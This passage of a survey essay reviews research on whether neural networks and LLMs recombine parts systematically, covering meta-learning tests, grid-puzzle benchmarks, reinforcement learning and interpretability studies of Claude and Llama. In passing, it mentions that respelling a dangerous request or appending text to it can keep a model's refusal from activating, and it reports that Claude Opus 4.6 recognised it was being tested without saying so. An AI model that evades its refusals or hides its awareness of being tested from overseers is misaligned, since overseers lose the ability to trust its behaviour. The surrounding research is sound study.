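In the examples, "wif" means green, "dax" means red and "lug" means blue. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on its left with whatever is on its right. The last example shows that "blicket" applies before "kiki", so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

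The word "zup" appears only by itself, as "jump" did in SCAN, but anyone who understands the rules can work out that "zup fep" means three yellow discs.

A network trained only on this language could memorise that "dax" means red. Lake and Baroni's method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, prevents this by training the network on 100,000 small languages, with words and rules that change from one language to the next. Each time, the network receives the examples and a question together, much as an LLM receives a prompt, and has to produce the discs. Because the meaning of "dax" in one language doesn't help with the next, the network has to learn to work out meanings from the examples. Its weights stay fixed during the test.

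Twenty-five people and the network then answered the same ten questions. The people were right 80.7% of the time. The network, in the most systematic of ten training runs, was right 82.4% of the time when its answers were sampled according to the probabilities it gave them, and 100% of the time when it always gave its most probable answer. An identical network with ordinary training got every question wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met the challenge Fodor and Pylyshyn set in 1988.

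The network's 82.4% is close to people's 80.7% partly because of how it was trained. For 20% of the questions, Lake and Baroni trained it on human-like answers, many of them wrong, and they chose that share to reflect how often people had erred. The network's perfect score is better evidence that it could recombine the words. The method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but the network still failed on every command that needed a longer sequence of actions than it had practised. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically produce kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised.

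### Small changes that break the network

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers. They used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 random instructions and ran each with every possible assignment of words to colours. The network solved 51 of the instructions under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

The network failed on some instructions that were nearly identical to ones it could handle. In the vocabulary above, it could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep" but often failed on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", which should give three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. Across 4,320 assignments, it got the second instruction right 46% of the time. Shuffling the examples raised this to 64%, although their order carries no information.

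Accuracy also depended on the colour of the word that had appeared only by itself. With the examples in a fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The colours are only labels, so a system that had grasped the rules should be equally accurate with all of them.

The 24 instructions that the network solved under some assignments but not others are therefore stronger evidence against systematic understanding than the 25 it never solved. A network could fail an instruction every time because it consistently groups the words in an unintended way. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports several errors of this kind in another version of the network. But no sensible grouping gives the right answer for green and the wrong one for yellow.

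Woydt and colleagues also questioned how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking the network during training, 179 used a combination of rules that already occurred among the 100,000 training languages, ignoring differences in labelling. The network could have learned common patterns of rules and filled in the labels from the examples. Even so, it got only 41% of the answers right in its worst language, where it often confused the words for "twice" and "thrice".

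Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. Every rule in the original training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for higher numbers. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which only requires returning the same disc. When the rule was outside the range, the network also failed to copy answers given in the examples. A new network trained without any rules that produced four discs could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though it had practised shorter and longer repetitions.

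Nobody has given people these extra tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do much better, and they are surely right about repeating a disc four times. Their prediction is less obvious for long strings of nonsense words, since people got about a fifth of the original questions wrong.

### Behaving systematically and explaining why

Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that even a perfect score would not explain why the network is systematic, just as a complete list of sentences does not explain why none is missing. To explain this, Lake and Baroni would have to identify something about the network or its training that prevents it from learning to handle only some of the combinations.

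The training doesn't guarantee this result, since some of the ten runs were more systematic than others. Lake and Baroni could still answer that practice explains it. A network that has to interpret 100,000 changing languages is likely to learn a general procedure, because memorising separate answers would not work. This is a reasonable start, and it also explains why the network fails at one and nine repetitions, which it never practised. But it explains a narrower ability than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since people who learn to repeat something eight times don't need separate training to repeat it nine times.

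Failure on a test also doesn't establish what a network represents internally, because the network can represent the parts of a sentence properly but fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues therefore recommend combining controlled tests with direct inspection of the network.

### Holding people to the same standard

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that critics hold neural networks to a standard that people don't meet. People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, someone might accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", although the conclusion doesn't follow. LLMs make similar mistakes. People also struggle with grammatical sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Linguists usually blame limited memory rather than a poor grasp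 of grammar, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest judging some neural network failures on long inputs the same way.

They also think LLMs are much better at recombination than the networks of the SCAN era. Even for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Later models could write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem.

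The figure for GPT-2 is good evidence that the model did more than repeat stored sentences, because researchers could compare its output with its training data. It is weaker evidence about meaning, since a sentence can have a new and correct structure and still be false. The poem is harder to judge because many poems would count as a success, whereas a SCAN command has only one right answer. Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between people and networks is smaller than it has ever been, but they accept that it remains. For instance, changing the capitals or spelling in a dangerous request can lead an LLM to answer it when it should refuse.

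They also suggest that symbols and networks explain different things. Symbolic rules can describe the problem a mind has to solve, while a network describes how the mind solves it, approximately and with characteristic errors. This would explain why people look systematic most of the time without following the rules exactly. It wouldn't satisfy Goodale and Mascarenhas, who want to know why the approximation should be complete.

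### Tests of large language models

The network that Goodale and Mascarenhas criticise was specially trained and has only about 1.4 million weights, thousands of times fewer than even a small LLM. It can't process any word outside a fixed list of eight. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about LLMs. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023 without special training, but that model is now several generations old.

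In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In one puzzle, an object's shape might determine that it rotates, its colour that it moves one square to the right, and a particular neighbour that it grows to the left. The model sees examples of each rule alone and of each pair of rules together. It must then draw the result for an object to which all three rules apply. In an easier version, the model sees three examples of the full combination.

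| | Shown the full combination | Shown only single rules and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 8B, trained on grid puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| Small network trained by meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, was the best of the three general-purpose models on the easier version but the worst on the harder one. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the rules.

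The Mistral model's score on the harder version rose from 0.7% to 78.2% when the researchers briefly trained it on each puzzle's examples instead of only showing them in the prompt. The examples evidently contained enough information for the model to learn to combine the rules, but it didn't do so when they were only in the prompt. This is a problem for anyone who explains a new set of rules to an LLM in a prompt, though the general-purpose models tested here date from 2024 and early 2025, and o3-mini ran at its lowest effort setting.

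Stronger models had similar trouble in *COGITAO* (2025), another set of grid puzzles. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did reasonably well on familiar combinations, but their scores fell steeply on new ones. Models did much better when the puzzle named each operation, as in "rotate90", than when it used a code such as "t1" and they had to infer the rule. The names let a model use what it had already learned about rotation, so part of the difficulty may be learning the operations from a few examples rather than combining them.

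Invented human languages give a more encouraging result. In *ConlangBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both correctly translated "A woman is reading" into Klingon, the language of a fictional people in *Star Trek*, as "laDtaH be'". One small open-weight model replied "nuqneH", a well-known Klingon greeting. But this is a single sentence, and we can't be sure what the two successful models had already seen, because Klingon lessons and dictionaries are easy to find online.

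### Training on the parts

Many developers now train LLMs with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Several experiments have tested whether a model that learns two skills this way can then combine them, and the results vary by task.

In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had learned two operations only separately scored 0% on problems that required applying one after the other. Further reinforcement learning on the separate operations didn't help, though it could when the earlier training had included some combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in school and competition mathematics. After reinforcement learning, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model often scored above 69% on individual skills, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems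 that required two of them.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found much better results for programming. A model with four billion weights learned to write simulations of bouncing objects, including some in a rotating box and others in a moving one. It then solved 60–70% of problems with combinations it had not trained on, such as a box that both rotated and moved, up from almost none before the training. The paper suggests that such combinations are easier because the model can merge two pieces of a program, whereas a hard maths problem may require a new line of reasoning.

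How the parts fit together also matters within a single task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and produce formulas with structures they had not seen in training. But they remained weak at formulas with most of their structure on the right, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (1 + 2)), even compared with other formulas that had the same number of layers.

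These models are small, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. But they are evidence against treating recombination as one ability that a model either has or lacks. A model can recombine the pieces of a program but not the steps in a proof, or handle one arrangement of the same arithmetic but not another.

### Writing out the steps

Reasoning tokens can help because they turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. Suppose a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen English paired with German. Translating directly from English to German would require a skill it never practised, but if it writes down the French first, it needs only the two skills it has.

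Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyse this mathematically. Their main result limits the error on the whole problem by the sum of the errors on its steps. Put in terms of simple mistakes, if eᵢ is the chance of a mistake at step i when everything before it is correct, then for a problem with T steps

P(wrong final answer) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

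The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step went wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, a ten-step problem has at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer, even if the model has never seen that sequence of steps. With a hundred steps, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Liang and colleagues construct a case in which errors do build up this way, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

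Researchers trained models on sequences of simple operations on symbols to test whether they could recombine known parts. Models that learned to write out the intermediate results could handle longer sequences and new combinations, while models trained to give only the answer could not. The written steps had to keep track of the current state of the problem. For example, if a model translates a sentence into French but leaves out a word, it can't recover that word when it translates the French into German.

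The formula assumes that the model takes the right steps. That may be why reasoning helped o3-mini so little on the grid puzzles, where it had to find the rules before applying them in turn. An earlier comparison, *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025), also found a limited benefit. When asked to write sentences that mentioned given concepts in a given order, OpenAI's o1-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length, but o1-mini still sometimes failed.

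### Letting a program do the combining

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that LLMs can now solve some problems that no person can, but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Their remedy is to put the model inside a *harness*, a program that manages what the model reads and does. In the most successful version, the harness stores a long document outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the document into short pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the results.

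Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, its scores on the long tasks rose nearly in step with those on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. The harness also helped the model apply what it had learned to a different subject. After training to sort questions by type, it could use the same approach to sort messages into spam and genuine ones, in documents four times as long.

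Each copy of the model is given only a short, familiar problem, so the approach works only if the full problem can be divided into such pieces and the copies solve them reliably. A good score for the model and harness together is not evidence that the model alone is systematic. The arrangement is fairly close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, since an explicit program combines the parts. The difference is that a neural network writes the program.

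## Evidence from inside the models

Very different procedures can produce the same answers, so behavioural tests give only limited evidence about which one a model uses. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a neural network. The field of *mechanistic interpretability* uses this access to try to work out what procedure a trained network follows. Researchers can sometimes find out whether a network contains something like LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, or EQUATION, the formula.

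### How researchers find features and circuits

A model keeps lists of numbers for its tokens. Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a flat map, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers look for *features*, which are directions in this space that stand for something, such as a disease or a city.

The simplest way to find a feature is to compare averages. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on texts about bridges and (1, 2) on all texts. The difference is (4, 0), so the bridge feature points along the first number.

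This works only for features that researchers think to look for. They can't find the rest by examining single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got round this by training a second network to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The second network has 30 million replacement units. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing.

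A unit can respond to a subject without representing it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes three tests that Adly Templeton and colleagues ran in 2024 on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. It was most active only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When Templeton and colleagues raised the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

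The third test shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it uses ten times the maximum, which is far outside normal operation. Switching a feature off, or swapping it for another at a normal strength, is better evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out a procedure. To find one, Lindsey and colleagues calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then remove the minor contributions. The result is an *attribution graph*. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one path in the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

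To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", changing the state features would not have produced the capital of California.

This check is essential because an attribution graph describes the imitation network, which only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. These show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but not how common they are.

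### Addition as rotation

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues gave one of the first complete accounts of a procedure learned by a neural network. They studied a small network that had learned modular addition, the task on which Freeborn later trained a network. As Queloz and Beckmann explain, the network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. With 113 numbers, each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. For 110 + 5, the network adds 350.4 degrees to 15.9 degrees and gets 366.4. Because a full turn returns to the start of the circle, this is the same angle as 6.4 degrees, which represents the correct answer, 2, the remainder when 115 is divided by 113.

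The network then has to turn the angle back into a number. It gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how far c is from the sum:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is the speed of a circle, the number of times it goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 113. On a slow circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. A faster circle widens that gap but gives some numbers further away almost the same score as the answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles. The table shows how this works for 110 + 5, with two speeds chosen for illustration.

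| Possible answer | Speed 1 | Speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 8 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 19 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

On either circle alone, the correct answer scores less than 0.002 higher than the next-best answer. With both circles, it leads by more than 0.12, and more circles would widen the gap.

This procedure gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers, including those the network never saw in training. It is a very clear case of systematic understanding, but the network learned only modular addition, while a language model has to learn arithmetic alongside everything else.

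### One mechanism for numbers, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a related mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When asked, for example, which month is eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with twelve positions and could have found the answer by moving eight steps round from June.

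The model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. The addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the network. These neurons also use circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. On the circle with period 20, these four numbers have different positions.

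When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, the model's accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer instead lowered it only to 86%. They also copied activity between tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" could make the model answer "February" to a question about other months, and activity from "six months after August" could make it answer "14" to an unrelated sum. These transfers didn't always work, but the successes would be hard to explain if the model had a separate set of memorised answers for each task.

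The twelve-position circle suggests that researchers looking for understanding inside models can be misled by a structure that fits the task. The circle matches the calendar perfectly, but it has no apparent role in the addition. If Feucht and colleagues had stopped after finding it, they could easily have attributed the wrong procedure to the model.

Llama answered 82% of these questions correctly for offsets of up to twelve months, and most errors came when the answer ran past December. Feucht and colleagues also looked at questions it got wrong, including some with longer offsets, such as twenty months after October. When they copied the activity from these questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total (30 for the October example) in 63% of cases. It had often done the addition correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

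Llama therefore understands addition systematically, but its understanding of how to convert sums into months is fragile. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards. A different mechanism may handle questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July". The study also doesn't explain how the conversion works.

### A diagnosis

Medicine has no single procedure like addition, so understanding it depends more on connecting the right facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt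 did not name.

The attribution graph shows that features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. This suggests that Claude had learned more than which words tend to appear near "visual disturbances". Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the bile system, were active too. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis.

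The change is good evidence that Claude's answer depended on identifying the disease. If Claude had relied only on direct associations between words, suppressing the preeclampsia features should have had much less effect. However, this was a textbook case. In another example, a man had symptoms of heart failure and Claude sensibly asked about chest pain, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another. They write that Claude seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

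### Evidence for a patchwork

Other studies have found collections of narrow rules where we might expect a general procedure. In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that a Llama 3 model did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". According to Queloz and Beckmann, each heuristic applies only to a limited range of numbers.

This may be largely compatible with the findings of Feucht and colleagues, who studied a model from the same family, although the two seem to conflict. Two of their 28 neurons deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. Neither can compute the sum, and switching off both moves some of the model's confidence from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers. A researcher who looked at these neurons one by one could reasonably describe them as a bag of rules. Systematic understanding depends on whether the rules together cover all the cases.

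Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial rules. When it adds 36 and 59, one path inside the model estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the correct answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed no sign of this method. Claude learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate adjustment of its weights, so the two don't have to match. GPT-4o showed the same kind of gap when it explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it, but Claude's answer was correct and the method it described also works.

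The rule about last digits is memorised, but it is much more general than a memorised sum, because a hundred such rules give the last digit of the sum for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the year 1995, which is 1959, the year before the journal began, plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

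Some shortcuts have no such merit. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 experiment in which Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model did this reliably, but partly by using actors' names that tended to appear in one kind of review. Parts of the network used these names to shift the verdict toward positive or negative before the model had fully processed the review. Swapping in the name of an actor associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the result. A high score on similar reviews would not have revealed this shortcut.

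GPT-2 can also do the same task in several ways. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Queloz and Beckmann discuss, searched the model for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task with all the others switched off. It then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Twenty searches produced several working circuits that overlapped very little. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could still do the task with any one of them removed.

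This result shows that no single circuit is necessary. It doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses all of them, since a circuit may be able to do the task alone but contribute little when the whole network runs. It also doesn't mean that the model's competence is case by case. A person who can multiply 25 by 12 either on paper or by taking a quarter of 1,200 doesn't understand multiplication any less because they know two methods.

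### The taxi and its map

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences listing a taxi's starting point, destination and turns. The best one, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that could not exist. Its performance also fell sharply when they frequently forced the taxi to turn away from its destination. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

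Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same model and found a largely accurate map. The model had a feature for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, the researchers could recognise this from the model's activity at least 90% of the time. To test for streets, they activated the feature for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which other intersection's feature increased most. The correct intersection's feature ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

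The model also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues replaced the feature for the taxi's real position with the feature for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 200 trials, the model chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they used random intersections instead, and never when they changed nothing. A separate feature represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but seldom reached distant destinations.

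Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to how the model locates the taxi on the map. The model represents each of 4,516 intersections as a direction in a small part of its internal space, so the directions overlap. In training, rides usually started nine moves from the destination, while half of the test rides started at least 32 moves away. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the taxi's position weakens. The signal for a different intersection can then become the strongest, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Confusing two intersections often does no harm, because those with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

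To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the test with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

I find this convincing as a reply to Vafa and colleagues' inference, but it doesn't answer all of their criticism. The repair gave the model the taxi's location, which a good navigator has to work out. Even with this help, the model failed on more than a quarter of the detours, so locating the taxi was not its only problem. We could also count the crowding as a fault in the map itself, as we would with a paper map printed so small that nearby junctions blurred together.

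The result also depends on the training data. Vafa and colleagues had trained other models on the shortest routes between two points, or on slightly altered versions of those routes. In these models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably recognise the taxi's position at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively. These models apparently never learned an accurate map, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion may be right about them. We can't tell from a bad route alone whether the model that produced it had learned an accurate map.

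An accurate map doesn't guarantee good navigation either. A smaller model trained on routes that wandered at random had a map of similar quality, but it completed 96.7% of the ordinary test rides and 77.5% of the detours without an illegal move. It tracked the taxi's location better than the larger model did.

### Polyphony

Queloz and Beckmann, who also worked on the taxi study, use cases like these to argue for a new account of what it means for an AI model to understand. They compare an LLM to a jury with new members every day, where each day stands for a layer of the model. Each day's jurors read the notes that earlier jurors left on a table, add their own and go home, just as each layer adds to a shared list of numbers. Some jurors are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the jury has to deliver one verdict on the last day.

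Queloz and Beckmann use the word *polyphony* for the condition in which many mechanisms of uneven reliability jointly produce a model's output. The critic Mikhail Bakhtin used the word for the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. Queloz and Beckmann prefer it to "fractured", the word in Freeborn's hypothesis, because a fracture suggests that something whole has broken, and they think having many mechanisms can make a model more accurate and robust.

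Some of these mechanisms are worth trusting. Queloz and Beckmann call them *sound circuitry*, meaning features, connections and circuits that mirror the structure of a subject well enough to give reliable answers when the model uses them. The addition neurons in Llama and the path through preeclampsia in Claude are examples. A model can contain sound circuitry and still give a wrong answer, for four reasons:

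- *The circuitry is unused.* Adding certain text to the end of a dangerous request, for example, can prevent a model's mechanism for refusing such requests from becoming active.
- *The model misapplies it.* The taxi model consults an accurate map but looks in the wrong place.
- *Other mechanisms outvote it.* Researchers found a circuit that judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms respond to whether its statements are plausible. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.
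- *The model runs out of computation.* If it has to answer at once, it may not have room to coordinate what it knows, and more reasoning tokens can help.

There is good evidence for the third reason. When a model made mistakes in matching brackets, researchers strengthened its more reliable mechanisms, and its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. Another experiment compared a base model with a version of it trained to reason. The base model could already plan, check its work and go back over a step, but it was poor at choosing when to do so. A simple program that steered it towards the right step at the right time closed most of the gap between the two models.

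### Two fallacies

If models are polyphonic, two natural ways of reasoning about them are unsafe. Queloz and Beckmann call one the *localisation fallacy*. Researchers commit it when they find a sound circuit for a task, see that it is inactive on some new cases, and conclude that the model doesn't understand those cases. That conclusion assumes that the model has no other sound circuit for them, but the searches of GPT-2 show that a model may have several.

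The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is the mistake of concluding that an answer shows no understanding because a crude rule helped produce it. For example, one rule might estimate that a sum is near 92, and another might determine that it ends in 5. Neither result is enough to find the sum, but together they give 95, so the two rules are parts of a sound method.

Both warnings are useful, but the evidence still matters. If we know of only one sound circuit for a task and it is inactive, we should be less confident in the answer until someone finds another. When researchers discover a crude rule, they still have to show that other mechanisms make up for its weaknesses, and no mechanism did so reliably for the actors' names.

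### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in a given case as follows: a model understands what it is doing when the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the output. For a given task and range of cases, the model understands a whole subject to the extent that this holds across the range. The circuitry can combine several partial mechanisms and can differ from case to case.

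This lets them separate two things that a score combines. The *depth* of a model's understanding is how accurate and general its circuitry is. Its *hold* is how reliably the model activates that circuitry correctly and lets it control the answer. A model that contains only LOOK-UP but always uses it has shallow understanding with a firm hold. It is right for whole numbers of seconds and wrong for the rest. A model that contains EQUATION, but in which a crude guess overrides the formula on a quarter of questions, has deep understanding with a weak hold. If a quarter of the questions involve fractions of a second, both models could score 75%.

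Queloz and Beckmann say that it is hard to distinguish depth from hold by behaviour alone. Good tests could distinguish them in simple cases like this one, because one model's errors all involve fractions and the other's need not. But researchers can look for such a pattern only if they know which cases to compare, and in medicine or law they often don't.

The distinction also affects what a developer should do. A model that lacks sound circuitry needs more training on the subject. If the model has the circuitry but doesn't use it reliably, further training on when to use it, or more reasoning tokens, may be enough.

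### Whether the account can be wrong

If a model with sound circuitry can still fail in four ways, a defender can explain any mistake by saying that the model had the right mechanism and didn't use it. Claims that a model understands would tell us very little if no failure could ever count against them.

The definition avoids this problem for particular answers because it requires sound circuitry to control the output, so unused circuitry does not count. When GPT-2's verdict on a review changes with the actor's name, the model did not understand that review, even if it contains sound circuitry that it didn't use. Likewise, the taxi model does not understand the rides on which it loses track of the taxi.

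The claim that a model contains sound circuitry *somewhere* is much harder to refute. Researchers can establish it by finding the circuitry, but if they find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place or used the wrong tools. A failed search is stronger evidence when the same method has succeeded on a similar model. The taxi study found an accurate map in one model but, using the same methods, found only poor maps in two others, which is reasonable evidence that those two had no accurate map.

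Researchers may also find structure that they have supplied themselves. With millions of features to choose from, they may be able to match some to almost any theory. The best protection is to make predictions in advance and compare the results with the effects of random changes of the same size. Lindsey and colleagues labelled their features before testing them, and Beckmann and colleagues used random controls.

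The range of cases also has to be fixed in advance. If someone claims that a model understands addition but excludes each kind of sum it gets wrong, no result could refute the claim. The claim can be tested if it is stated for a definite range, such as all sums of two-digit numbers. Queloz and Beckmann require every claim to have a stated range, but this helps only if people keep to that range after seeing the results.

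### From small models to the largest

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Queloz and Beckmann treat the findings as proof of what is possible. If a small transformer can learn a general procedure by predicting tokens, a larger one should be able to as well.

They also offer reasons to expect larger models to generalise better. Larger networks seem less likely to get stuck on a poor solution during training, and more likely to reach a simple one. They also have room for rare tasks, which a small network learns less well because common tasks take up its capacity. These arguments make it less likely that large models just memorise more, but they don't show which procedures a particular model has learned. The evidence for patchworks doesn't necessarily apply to larger models either, since a frontier model may add 36 and 59 quite differently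 from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Large models may also be more centrally coordinated than the jury comparison suggests. Anthropic reports finding a mental "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. If many mechanisms share such a workspace, they may be better coordinated than those in GPT-2.

Researchers disagree about how well they can study the largest models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was a misdiagnosis, at least in the image model that helped persuade the field of it. He writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights without first training an imitation. He presents this as a working hypothesis. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work well thought through but points out that nobody outside the leading companies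 knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. Even if it does, researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have to find out how the neurons combine.

The leading teams have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, because full understanding has proved difficult and the need for practical tools has grown. Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so their text reveals less about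 how they reach an answer.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

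Such descriptions are much easier to read than a graph of features, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful explanations. The descriptions also aren't enough to judge understanding, because one might mention preeclampsia without showing whether it determined the answer. Researchers would still have to suppress the concept and see what changed. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

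## Success on unsolved problems and errors in professional use

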